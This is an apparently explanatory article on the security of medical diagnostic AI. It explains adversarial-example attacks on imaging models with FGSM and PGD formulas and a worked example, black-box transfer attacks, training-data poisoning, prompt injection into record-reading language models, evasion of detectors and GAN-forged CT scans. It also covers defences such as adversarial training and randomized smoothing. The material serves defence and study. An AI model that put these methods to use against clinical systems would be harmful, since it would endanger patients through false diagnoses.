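# Cybersecurity of AI systems in medical diagnosis and other critical uses

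## What a diagnostic AI system consists of and what attackers want from it

A diagnostic AI system is software that takes in medical data, such as an X-ray, a heart trace or the text of a patient's record, and returns a finding that helps a clinician decide what is wrong. Its central component is a model, whose behaviour comes from training on data, not from rules that a programmer wrote. Securing the system means protecting both the ordinary hospital computers and networks, which criminals have attacked for years, and the model, which people can attack in ways that have no counterpart in ordinary software. Vehicles, power grids and industrial plants also use models, and much of the same reasoning applies to them.

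The best public count of medical devices that contain AI comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which lists those it has authorised for sale in the United States. Golshani and Joseph (2026), in *Three Decades of Food and Drug Administration Authorizations*, counted 1,430 authorisation records on that list from September 1995 to December 2025. The FDA's radiology panel reviewed 1,094 of them (76.5%). The agency authorised fewer than two a year on average until 2014, and 331 in 2025. The list had grown to 1,614 entries by its September 2026 update, according to *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide by the consultancy IntuitionLabs.

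Authorisations do not measure clinical use. Each record is one FDA decision, so a new version of an old product counts again, and hospitals may never buy a cleared device. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, analysed the same 1,430 records and warn that "authorization is not adoption". The list also omits much health-care AI, because, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) notes, the FDA regulates only a subset of it as medical devices. A survey of 1,016 authorisations up to December 2024, which IntuitionLabs cites, found no large language models, so assistants that summarise records or draft notes were largely missing from the count.

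### One chest X-ray, from scanner to report

Radiology probably leads partly because medical images share a common format, which Golshani and Joseph say made large training collections easier to assemble. The same format makes a scan's route through a hospital predictable, so an attacker can learn it as easily as a developer can.

*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes one such route in routine care. The LungIMPACT trial ran a commercial model called qXR on 93,326 chest X-rays at five National Health Service (NHS) trusts in England. *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting* (Chatterjee, Duda and colleagues, 2024) gives more technical detail about a similar system at a US hospital group, which looks for fatty liver on abdominal CT scans. An outsider with no legitimate access could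 interfere along either route, as could an insider such as a technician, or a supplier who makes or maintains one of the parts.

The route begins when a radiographer takes the picture and the X-ray machine stores it as a DICOM file. DICOM is the standard format and network protocol for medical images, and each file holds the picture, the patient's details and the machine's settings. An insider could attach the wrong name at this point or substitute another picture. Carelessness by a supplier can be as serious as a deliberate attack. Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025), in *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, note that the camera behind IDx-DR, a product that detects diabetic eye disease, comes with a computer running Windows 7, an old operating system with known vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can abuse).

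The machine then sends the file across the hospital network to the picture archiving and communication system (PACS), which stores images and passes them on to viewers and models. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020) reports that imaging systems, including workstations and servers, had the most security issues of any connected medical devices in use. Part of the reason may be that DICOM permits encryption but doesn't require it. Equipment makers and hospitals decide whether to use it, according to *Security*, the DICOM standards body's guidance. *Is That Really My X-Ray?* (2026) describes how an outsider who finds an unprotected server on the internet could use the protocol's ordinary commands for searching, retrieving and storing images to copy scans or plant false ones.

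The image goes from the PACS to the model. In LungIMPACT, it left the hospital with a code in place of the patient's name and went to qXR in the cloud. The US group ran its own server in a commercial cloud and reached it over a private connection. On that server, a program called an orchestrator checked each study's billing code and slice thickness before choosing an algorithm, and over 60 days it rejected 1,706 of the 2,697 studies that arrived. Someone who edited those fields could probably keep a scan from reaching the model without changing the image. The supplier has the most power at this stage, because whoever built the model, or tampered with it before delivery, has already influenced every result it will produce.

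The results travel back by the same kinds of link. qXR sorted its findings into 29 classes of abnormality. *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS* describes how it returned an extra image to the PACS with the suspicious region marked and labelled. On randomly chosen days, the system also sent an alert to the worklist, the queue of images awaiting a report, so that staff could read the suspicious ones first. In the US system, the measurements also went into the reporting software, where they filled in a template when the radiologist opened it. An attacker who can alter these messages can change the results that staff see without tampering with the original image or the model.

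The clinician is the last part of the system. In LungIMPACT, a radiologist or a specially trained radiographer wrote the report with the marked-up image available, and clinicians made the final decision. Chatterjee and colleagues gave their radiologists a coloured overlay showing which pixels the software had identified as liver and spleen, so that they could reject a bad measurement.

Protecting only the diagnostic product leaves most of this route open. Mitra and colleagues manually reviewed 15 authorised devices and judged 11 of them vulnerable to false data arriving through connected equipment. For MammoScreen, which detects breast cancer, the false data could enter through a PACS server. They matched published vulnerabilities to the equipment around each device but did not carry out the attacks, so the figure counts devices with a plausible attack path.

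### A language model that reads patient records

A language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to produce text in response to what a user writes. A vision-language model also accepts images. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* gives examples of specialised models, which interpret pathology slides or heart ultrasounds, and general models such as GPT-4o.

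In *EHR-MCP*, Masayoshi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025) connected the language model GPT-4.1 to the patient record database of Keio University Hospital in Tokyo. In such a system, the model receives a clinician's request and outputs a query. A software tool runs the query on the database and adds the result to the model's input. This cycle repeats until the model produces an answer. The Keio system retrieved simple items almost perfectly but had trouble with complex tasks.

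Such a system can also have write access to health records. *PhysicianBench* (2026) tests models on a simulated record server that uses FHIR, the standard for exchanging health records. The models can look up laboratory results, notes and prescriptions, and also order drugs, request scans and send messages to patients.

Attackers can interfere at points similar to those on the X-ray's route. The important difference is that patient records contain text by many authors, including other hospitals and sometimes the patient, and the model receives all of it in the same stream as the clinician's request. An outsider may therefore only need to write a document that somebody files in the record. An insider can edit a note, and a supplier can deliver a model that someone has already corrupted. Each of these attacks can do more harm if the system has permission to write to the record. *Cybersecurity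 of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) would let an assistant draft a medication change but require a clinician's approval before the medication list changes.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers classify harms by which of three properties an attacker has compromised. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see the data. If it is lost, an employer or relative could learn of a patient's HIV diagnosis, and that disclosure can't be undone. Integrity means that no one has altered the data or results without permission. If someone erases a small tumour from a scan, the patient may go untreated while the tumour grows.

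Availability means that the system works when people need it, and it can fail without any attacker. At the US group, the model finished all 991 analyses it began, but results reached the PACS and the reporting software for only 784 of them because network connections failed. A missing liver measurement does little damage, but a missing stroke alert could seriously harm a patient. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* cites a review of 38 studies in which automated triage cut the time to a stroke report by 20.5 minutes on average. That time saving is lost if an attacker floods the server with traffic.

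The harm from an attack depends on how much the clinic relies on the AI's output. In LungIMPACT, the priority alerts cut the median time to a report from 47 hours to 34 but did not change the time to a CT scan or to a lung cancer diagnosis. An attacker who controlled only those alerts would probably have delayed few diagnoses. Tampering with the marks on the image could do much more harm, because the reader sees them while writing the report.

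### Why a learned component fails differently

A little notation helps here. Write the model as a function f(x; w), where x is the input, for instance the pixels of an X-ray, and w is a long list of numbers called weights. Training is the search for weights that make the model's errors small on a set of examples with known answers. With N examples, each an image xᵢ with its correct label yᵢ, the training program looks for the w that minimises

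(1/N) · Σ loss( f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ )

where the loss measures how far an answer is from the label. Inference is the use of the finished model: w stays fixed, a new patient's image goes in as x, and an answer comes out. A classifier is a model whose answer is a category. It typically computes a score for "nodule", say, and reports a nodule if the score passes a threshold.

Mistakes are easier to locate in a written rule, such as an alarm that sounds when blood glucose falls below a set level, than in a neural network. If the programmer typed the wrong level, the mistake is on one line, and an engineer can find it, correct it and ship a patch, the update that removes a vulnerability. A neural network may have millions of weights, and no single weight represents "nodule", so when the network misses a nodule, there is no one line to correct. Mitra and colleagues observe that even developers find the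 behaviour of such models hard to interpret.

An attacker can also get a wrong answer from a correctly written program. Every multiplication in f may run as the engineers intended, on a server with no vulnerabilities, and f may still have the wrong value at the x that the attacker has prepared. Code review will not reveal this error, and nobody can test every possible X-ray.

Repair is slower for the same reason. The usual remedy is to retrain the model with better examples, but the new weights also change its answers to other images. A model that now catches the attacker's image may miss nodules it used to find, so the manufacturer has to validate it again. If the corruption came from training data that is still in use, retraining will reproduce it. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, add that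 errors rooted in the weights look like the model's natural output, and standard validation does not tell them apart.

The notation also gives a short description of the four families of attack:

- Altered inputs: the attacker changes x, often too slightly for a person to see, so that a sound model gives the wrong answer.
- Corrupted training: the attacker changes the examples, or the weights themselves, so that the model misbehaves on inputs nobody has touched.
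- Injected instructions: the attacker places text in x that a language model treats as a command, although it comes from an untrusted source.
- Data extraction: the attacker studies the model's answers to learn about the patients in its training data, or gets a model connected to records to disclose them.

Hospitals sometimes train a model together without pooling their records, a method known as federated learning. Each hospital trains on its own patients' data and shares only updates to the model's parameters, w. This protects privacy but lets every participant influence the model. Abtahi and colleagues consider the case of one compromised hospital among many honest ones, which can send harmful updates while the others cannot inspect the data behind them.

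Whether any of these attacks is practical depends on the threat model, a statement of who might attack, what they can access and know, and what they want. Abtahi and colleagues assume an insider, such as a radiology technician or a research coordinator, who can add samples to the training data in the course of normal work but cannot touch the model's code or the deployed system. The attacker's knowledge matters as much as their access, and *Adversarial artificial intelligence in radiology* (Dietrich, Gong and Patlas, 2025) classifies attacks partly by that knowledge. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internal workings, including w. In a black-box attack, they do not, and can at most send inputs and observe the outputs. A white-box attack that succeeds in a laboratory is good evidence of risk to a model whose weights are public or stolen, but weaker evidence of risk to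 a commercial product whose weights stay on the maker's server.

### What attackers want

Insurance fraud was among the first motives that researchers described. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018) noted that US insurers often require a specific test result before they pay a claim. If a model judges the test, anyone who can push its output over the threshold can get the claim paid. The paper cited an estimate that medical fraud cost as much as $272 billion in 2011. It also predicted a similar incentive to cheat in drug trials once models rather than doctors judge whether a treatment worked. A dishonest clinic has an advantage over most attackers because it supplies the images itself and doesn't have to break into anything.

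There is less evidence that anyone does this. RecentlyHeard's *AI-powered Healthcare Fraud Has Insurers On Their Toes* reports that the US insurer Highmark is adding a tool to detect anomalies in medical images down to single pixels. The article also quotes a spokesperson for UPMC, another large US health organisation, who had not seen a significant number of AI-generated fraud attempts.

Criminals can extort a hospital without understanding its diagnostic model. Once inside the network, they can encrypt the hospital's files with ransomware and demand payment for the key, and the diagnostic system stops along with everything else. Thieves want the records, which hold names, diagnoses and clinical notes, and some may want the model. Goh and colleagues warn that an outsider can partly reconstruct a proprietary model by querying it many times.

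Other attackers want to cause damage. *Medicine in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists motives including personal revenge, organised crime, espionage and terrorism, and Abtahi and colleagues include sabotage of a rival health system. In a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *Fake X-rays created by AI fool radiologists*, Mickael Tordjman, who led a study of AI-generated X-rays, said that hackers inside a hospital network could insert fake images to change patients' diagnoses or undermine trust in the whole digital record. Tordjman also raised the possibility of fraudulent lawsuits over fractures that never happened.

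An attacker's motive affects how good the attack has to be. A fraudster can prepare fifty altered images and submit the one that works, but someone who wants to harm a particular patient has to succeed on that patient's scan, probably at the first attempt and without anyone noticing. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the intended wrong output, is therefore a poor measure of danger without knowing who is attacking and how many tries they get.

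### Attack, error and drift

Models make many mistakes without an attacker. In LungIMPACT, qXR and the radiology report disagreed on at least one finding in 28,261 X-rays, or 30.3% of the total. Expert reviewers found that the software had missed a nodule on 343 of these, and doctors later diagnosed lung cancer in 20 of those cases. On another 5,783 X-rays, the software had marked a nodule that the reviewers rejected. Data collection failures are common too. Mitra and colleagues cite a study of reports to the FDA about devices that use machine learning, which found that over 80% of the reported events came from missing or wrong data at the point of collection.

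Drift is a slower kind of failure. The incoming data gradually stop resembling the training data, perhaps because the hospital has bought new scanners or now serves an older population, and accuracy falls even though nobody has changed the model.

An attack differs from both because a person chooses the failure. Accuracy figures are averages over patients as they happen to arrive, so they do not measure how a system performs on cases an attacker has selected. A classifier that is right on 99% of ordinary X-rays may still be wrong on every image that someone has prepared to fool it.

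To clinic staff, though, these problems can look the same. Abtahi and colleagues warn that a corrupted model that fails one group of patients may be mistaken for a biased or drifting one, and so escape investigation for a long time. Retraining on recent data is a sensible response to drift, but it doesn't remove an attacker's access. Accuracy statistics alone will rarely show which problem a model has. Investigators need evidence that the attacker could not reach, such as the scanner's original file, to compare with the file the model received.

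## Small changes to an input that change the diagnosis

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. In medical imaging, the alteration is usually a faint pattern across the whole picture. A radiologist would still see a collapsed lung in the altered X-ray, but the model might now miss it. A forged scan, by contrast, fools people too. The idea predates today's neural networks. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) traces its first formal description to 2004, when researchers studied how spammers got past email filters.

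### Finding the change with a gradient

To reduce a model's loss, the training program computes a gradient, a list with one number per weight that gives how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. A program can also hold the weights w fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the image x, written ∇ₓL, which has one number per pixel. A positive number means that brightening the pixel slightly raises the loss, and a negative number means that darkening it slightly does.

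Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step attack called the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y; w))

Here x is the original image, x′ the altered one, y the correct label and L the loss. The sign function reduces each number to its sign, +1 or −1, so every pixel changes by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. If pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, an ε of 1/255 is one step on the usual scale of 256 grey levels.

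A single step works best if the gradient stays the same all the way from x to x′, which is only roughly true of a neural network. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y; w)) )

The subscript t counts the steps, and α is the step size, smaller than ε. The projection Π moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to that limit. To get a particular wrong answer, an attacker replaces y with that answer and lowers the loss instead of raising it.

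Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran projected gradient descent (PGD) from as many as 100,000 random starting points around a single image. The runs ended at different altered images but at nearly the same loss. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, which has become a standard test of robustness.

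### An example with 10,000 pixels

A logistic classifier is about the simplest model that can classify an image. It multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results to get a number called the logit, z. It then converts z into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Suppose such a classifier looks for nodules in images of 100 by 100 pixels, and its weights have a mean absolute value of 0.05. It gives one X-ray a score of 0.88, which corresponds to a logit of about 2. The attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.005 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the logit by 0.00025 on average, which is next to nothing, but there are 10,000 of them:

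10,000 × 0.05 × 0.005 = 2.5

The logit falls from 2 to −0.5 and the score from 0.88 to 0.38. If the threshold is 0.5, the classifier no longer reports a nodule, although no pixel has moved by more than about 1.3 grey levels. (The full 2.5 assumes that no pixel was already too close to black or white to move.)

If the attacker instead raised or lowered each pixel at random by the same amount, the effects on the logit would mostly cancel, and it would typically move by about 0.025, a hundredth as much. A manufacturer that tests its model with random noise therefore learns little about its vulnerability to attacks.

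For a logistic classifier, the fast gradient sign method finds the worst possible change within a set limit, ε. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and the attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% at a large ε of 0.25. They argued that neural networks are vulnerable for the same reason, since they behave almost linearly over short distances and many tiny effects add up. One of their networks got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A clinic could not catch errors like these by sending low-confidence results to a doctor.

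### Attacking a model without its weights

These calculations require w, which a manufacturer may keep secret. An attacker can instead train a substitute model for the same task, use it to compute the altered image, and send that image to the real model. This often works because, as Goodfellow and colleagues note, models with different designs and training data tend to misclassify the same altered images. The design of a medical model is also easier to guess, because nearly all the most successful published models for medical images started from one of a few standard networks, as *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* pointed out.

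The attacker can also estimate the gradient with repeated queries. They brighten one pixel slightly, send the image, and see how far the score moves. Doing this for each of 10,000 pixels takes about 10,000 queries for a single step, so in practice attackers change many pixels at once in random patterns and accept a rougher estimate. Defenders can make this harder by limiting the number of queries or by returning a plain yes or no instead of an exact score. An outsider can't query a model that only receives images from a hospital's own scanners.

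Knowledge of the imaging method can also help an attacker. In *Adversarial robustness of deep learning-based thyroid nodule segmentation in ultrasound*, Dietrich and McShannon (2026) designed two black-box attacks on a model that outlines thyroid nodules. One adds noise resembling speckle, the natural graininess of ultrasound, along the edge of the nodule.

### The first medical experiments

The same group's *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* reported the experiments behind the 2019 article. The researchers built three classifiers modeled on well-known published systems: one to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, one to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and one to detect melanoma in close-up photographs of skin.

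They attacked each classifier with 20 steps of PGD and with a patch, a small, clearly visible picture placed on top of the image. They optimised the patch over many images, positions and rotations so that it would work on any image. As a control, they pasted in patches made from ordinary images of the target class. For the black-box attacks, they used a separately trained substitute. The table gives the accuracy of each classifier.

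| Input | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| PGD, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Ordinary patch (control) | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

Guessing would get about half of these yes-or-no questions right if the two answers were equally common, so an accuracy of 0% means the attacker controls the answer. The black-box test somewhat favored the attacker because the substitute model had the same architecture as its target. The researchers also attacked their own models rather than commercial products.

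### Easier to attack, and at first easier to detect

Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, repeated the three tasks and measured how small the change could be. With a limit of 1/255 per pixel, PGD cut accuracy to below 1% on all three. They cite a figure of more than 8/255 for everyday photographs. Part of that gap may arise because the figure for photographs is for attacks that aim at one chosen wrong category, while Ma and colleagues counted any wrong answer as a success.

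Researchers have given two reasons why small changes to a medical image can change a model's diagnosis. Medical images are full of biological texture, so the model's output is sensitive to large areas that have nothing to do with the disease. More importantly, developers take very large networks designed for photographs and train them on much simpler tasks. The loss then rises steeply around each image, so a small change is enough to alter the diagnosis. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a later review, cites results in which a change of 0.004, about one grey level, reduced accuracy to 25.6% for CT, 23.9% for mammography and 6.4% for MRI.

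Ma and colleagues altered the small image, 224 pixels square, that goes into the network. An attack in a hospital would be harder, because the attacker would usually have to alter the full-size file. The pattern would then have to survive shrinking and rounding, and rounding erases any change of less than half a grey level in an 8-bit file.

The same researchers found that these attacks were easy to detect. They trained simple detectors on the network's features, the numbers it computes in its inner layers, and scored them by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random altered image as more suspicious than a random clean one. The best detectors scored above 98% against every attack, while detectors for everyday photographs often scored below 80% against some attacks. On medical images, the attack shifted the network's attention from the lesion to irrelevant regions, which produced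 features extreme enough to stand out. But the attacks in this experiment were not designed to evade a detector.

### Results on current models

Recent work has moved from single-purpose classifiers to foundation models, which developers train on very large collections and then adapt to many tasks. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, made one fixed noise pattern for microscope images of tissue. They used PGD to make a model's features for the altered image as different as possible from those for the original. Making the pattern took about 13 minutes and 900 images.

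The pattern reduced the accuracy of UNI2-h, the model used to make it, from 97.4% to 12.3%, which is close to guessing among nine tissue types. It also worked on models that were not used to make it, reducing Virchow2's accuracy from 97.2% to 25.5% and Prov-GigaPath's from 96.4% to 48.7%. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect, as one would expect from the arithmetic of the logistic classifier.

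Those figures are for small square patches of tissue, but a pathologist diagnoses from a whole slide. When Wang and colleagues attacked SlideChat, an assistant that answers questions about whole slides, its overall accuracy fell only from 54.2% to 49.1%. Accuracy fell more on some tasks. On oestrogen receptor status, which guides breast cancer treatment, it fell from 79.3% to 60.6%. The noise was also much stronger than in the 2019 experiments, with a limit of 20, presumably out of 255, and the researchers describe the changes as clearly visible on one dataset.

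Vision-language models have the same weakness. *SafeMed-R1* (2025) reports that the overall accuracy of medical models with ordinary fine-tuning fell to about 25% under PGD attacks. In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) attacked six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because the weights of those two are secret, the attack was developed on substitute models. Their program generated a plausible wrong diagnosis, then altered the scan only outside the diseased area until the substitutes' features for the image resembled those for the false diagnosis. In one case, the attack led a model to report that a brain MRI with a possible tumour was normal.

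Ghosh and colleagues had a language model score how far each answer had gone wrong in a clinically plausible way. The average was 0.79 for the open model InternVL and a little under 0.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These scores are not misdiagnosis rates. The changes were again fairly large, up to 16/255, and with a limit of 4/255, Gemini's score fell to 0.33. Models that reason before answering were generally more resistant, and *SafeMed-R1* also found an advantage for reasoning under attack. But the models Ghosh and colleagues compared differ in many other ways, so reasoning may not explain their result.

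Some systems look up similar cases or reports before they answer, and an altered image can make that search return the wrong ones. *Medusa* (Shang, 2025) reports an average success rate above 90% for such an attack, with well-chosen settings and no access to the target's weights. Attackers can also use image generators to make changes that look like natural variation in the patient. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) warns that a model that passes the usual gradient tests may still be vulnerable to such changes.

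### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training is the most successful practical defence. The developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the correct answer for each altered image. In the notation used for ordinary training, the program looks for the w that minimises

(1/N) · Σ max over δ of loss( f(xᵢ + δ; w), yᵢ )

where δ is any change that moves no pixel by more than ε. Finding the worst δ for an image is the attack, and choosing w to make even that loss small is the defence. In practice, the program runs PGD on each batch of images with the current weights and then trains on the results. If the attack takes ten steps, training needs roughly eleven times as much computing.

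In one network tested by Goodfellow and colleagues, adversarial training reduced the error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Attacks on photographs are harder to resist. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten categories, the best model of Mądry and colleagues classified 46% of images correctly under their strongest attacks and 64% under black-box attacks. They also found that a network needs to be considerably larger to resist attacks than to classify ordinary images. In medicine, *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* found that robustness improved as the share of altered images in training rose.

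Adversarial training usually makes a model somewhat less accurate on ordinary patients. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* concludes that such training rarely restores a model's original performance under attack and often lowers its overall accuracy. There are exceptions, such as Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifier, which became slightly more accurate. But a model trained to ignore faint patterns may also miss some that are early signs of disease.

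Suppose adversarial training lowers a model's accuracy from 94% to 92%. Among 10,000 patients, that means 200 more wrong answers even if nobody attacks the model. A hospital that uses the model to help a radiologist would probably reject that loss of accuracy, but an insurer that uses it to approve claims automatically, with money at stake on every image, might accept it.

### A guarantee within a small radius

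Unlike adversarial training, randomised smoothing offers proof, within limits, that a stronger attack will fail. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, take any classifier and run it on many copies of the image, each with different random noise drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier returns the most common answer.

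Let pA be the probability of the most common answer across the noisy copies, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that no change to the image smaller than R can alter the smoothed answer, where

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels.

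If σ = 0.5 and 90% of the noisy copies of an X-ray give "nodule" while 10% give "no nodule", then R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. The earlier attack on the logistic classifier moved 10,000 pixels by 0.005 each, so its size is √(10,000 × 0.005²) = 0.5. Because this is less than 0.64, no attack of that size could change the smoothed answer for this X-ray. If each pixel moved by 0.01, the size would be 1.0 and the guarantee would no longer apply.

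The proof considers the worst classifier that fits the observed probabilities. An attack of size d shifts all the noisy copies by the same amount. With two classes, the worst classifier still gives the original answer with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ). In the example, this is Φ(1.28 − 1) = 0.61, so "nodule" is still the majority answer.

A radius of 0.64 covers only slight changes to a larger image. A colour image 224 pixels square contains about 150,000 numbers, and changing each by one grey level makes a change of size 1.5, which is outside that radius. More noise extends the radius but blurs the picture. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer out to a radius of 0.5 for 49% of images, with an ordinary accuracy of 67%. For a radius of 3, the figures were 12% and 44%. The noise used for the larger radius might well hide a small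 nodule.

The method also requires running the model many times for each patient to estimate pA from samples. It guarantees only that the answer will stay the same, so if the model was wrong about the original X-ray, it will give the same wrong answer for the altered one.

### Why so many defences failed

Most published defences come without such a proof, and attackers have broken many of them. The usual mistake is to test a defence only against attacks designed before it existed. For instance, some defences add a step, such as rounding, that makes the gradient useless. PGD then fails and the model looks robust, but its vulnerable inputs remain, and an attacker can find them with a smooth approximation of the rounding step or with a substitute model. In 2018, *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* cited an analysis in which researchers had quickly broken a series of such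 defences.

Wang and colleagues first blurred the tissue images slightly, which removed most of the noise pattern and restored much of the lost accuracy. They then included the blur in the attack's calculation, so that PGD searched for a pattern that would survive it. The new pattern sharply reduced accuracy on all seven models despite the blur. They also tried a published defence that adds trained "robustness tokens" to the model. UNI2-h improved only from 12.3% to 14.4%, and Prov-GigaPath fell from 48.7% to 10.0%.

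Detectors have the same problem. *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks* (2020) added a term to the attack that keeps the altered image's features close to those of clean images. *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding* (2023) reports that attacks with this term got past leading detectors. The AUC above 98% is therefore a fair measure only against attackers who don't try to evade detection.

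Wang and colleagues trained a small detector to recognize their own noise pattern. It caught 99.7% of altered patches but wrongly flagged 1.3% of clean ones. At that rate, a laboratory that processes 100,000 clean patches would get about 1,300 false alarms, even if no one attacked it.

*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a detector for radiology that needs no training. It alters each image and measures how much the model's prediction changes. The paper reports unusually high detection rates and claims that no one can adapt an attack to it. Given the record of earlier defences, hospitals should wait to use the detector until independent researchers have tried to break it. Such tests may become easier to run. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether language models can break published image defences on their own, and engineers can use the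 same ability for automated audits.

### Could the attacker simply change the report?

All these attacks require someone to alter the image before the model receives it. Anyone who can change pixels in a hospital's archive could perhaps change the report too. An intruder who already controls the hospital's systems has little need for these attacks, because deleting a report or swapping two patients' names is easier than computing a gradient and can do as much harm.

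Altering an image can be useful to an attacker who supplies it to a model that somebody else runs. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* gives the example of a dermatologist who earns a fee for each mole removed. The insurer pays only if its own classifier finds the photograph suspicious. The dermatologist controls the camera and the image file but cannot access the insurer's computer or directly change the classifier's result.

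Such a dermatologist could send a photograph of another patient's melanoma. But images of skin, retinas and chests are often distinctive enough to identify a patient, so the insurer could compare each one with the patient's earlier images and with previous claims. The dermatologist could pass that check by adding noise to a photograph of the right patient. If the dermatologist chose only borderline moles, a human auditor would struggle to prove the classifier wrong. The dermatologist would also learn something about the model from every approval or refusal, much as an attacker does from a query.

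Drug companies that submit trial scans to a model have a similar opportunity to cheat. An insurer could alter images of mild eye disease so that the model finds nothing and the patient doesn't qualify for surgery.

Finlayson and colleagues suggest that the imaging device should compute a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the file, at the moment of capture, so that any later change to the file can be detected. This would reveal noise added afterwards, but not a patch stuck to the lens, because the patch would already be in the picture when the hash was computed. It also would not show that a doctor had tilted the camera, and rotating an image to a particular angle is sometimes enough to change the diagnosis.

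People may manipulate a model this way for reasons other than fraud. In *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, Slee (2019) argues that adversarial examples are surprisingly similar to the workarounds people use to fix a system's mistakes, and that the recommended countermeasures may do more harm than good. Finlayson and colleagues imagine a doctor who is certain that a patient needs an opioid and types phrases into the record to get past an insurer's risk model. A filter cannot distinguish that doctor's input from a fraudulent one, so an insurer that blocks such inputs also needs to let doctors appeal.

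In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues knew of no sophisticated attack of this kind in health care, although simpler versions were common. They cite advice on the Endocrine Society's website to bill for the component diseases of metabolic syndrome, rather than the syndrome itself, in patients with obesity, because insurers tend to reject claims that list the syndrome with obesity. As long as a different billing code gets the claim paid, few clinics need to alter an image. They will have more reason to do so if more insurers demand images as proof and let a model judge them.

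## Forged scans and exposed imaging networks

A forgery changes what a scan shows, unlike the faint noise of an adversarial example. If someone adds a convincing tumour to a CT scan or removes a real one, the radiologist and the model can both interpret the image correctly and still reach the wrong diagnosis.

### How a network fills in part of a scan

People could already paste a tumour from one scan into another with photo-editing software, but the result usually looks wrong because every scanner leaves its own grain in the picture and real tumours are usually attached to nearby structures such as the airways. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) solved both problems with a neural network.

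In this technique, called inpainting, a program blanks out a small block of the scan and a neural network fills the gap with tissue that fits the surroundings. The network is trained as the generator in a generative adversarial network (GAN), alongside a discriminator that learns to tell the filled blocks from real ones. Training the two against each other improves both, and only the generator is needed afterward.

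The training examples determine what the generator puts in the gap. Mirsky and colleagues trained one generator on blocks of lung that contained large nodules, so it fills any gap with a nodule. They trained another on blocks with only tiny, harmless nodules, so it replaces a tumour with healthy-looking lung. The rest of the scan is unchanged and still matches the patient's anatomy. The process needs no manual editing, so malware could run it in the short time between the scan and the diagnosis.

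### Three radiologists and 100 scans

The researchers gave three radiologists 100 lung scans, 70 tampered and 30 authentic. The radiologists read the first 80 without knowing about the attack. They diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients with injected nodules and called 94% of the patients with removed cancers healthy. They thought a third of the injected cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. They spent about ten minutes on each scan and made very few mistakes on the authentic ones, so carelessness doesn't explain the errors. A screening model that had won a $1 million competition in 2017 was wrong on every tampered case.

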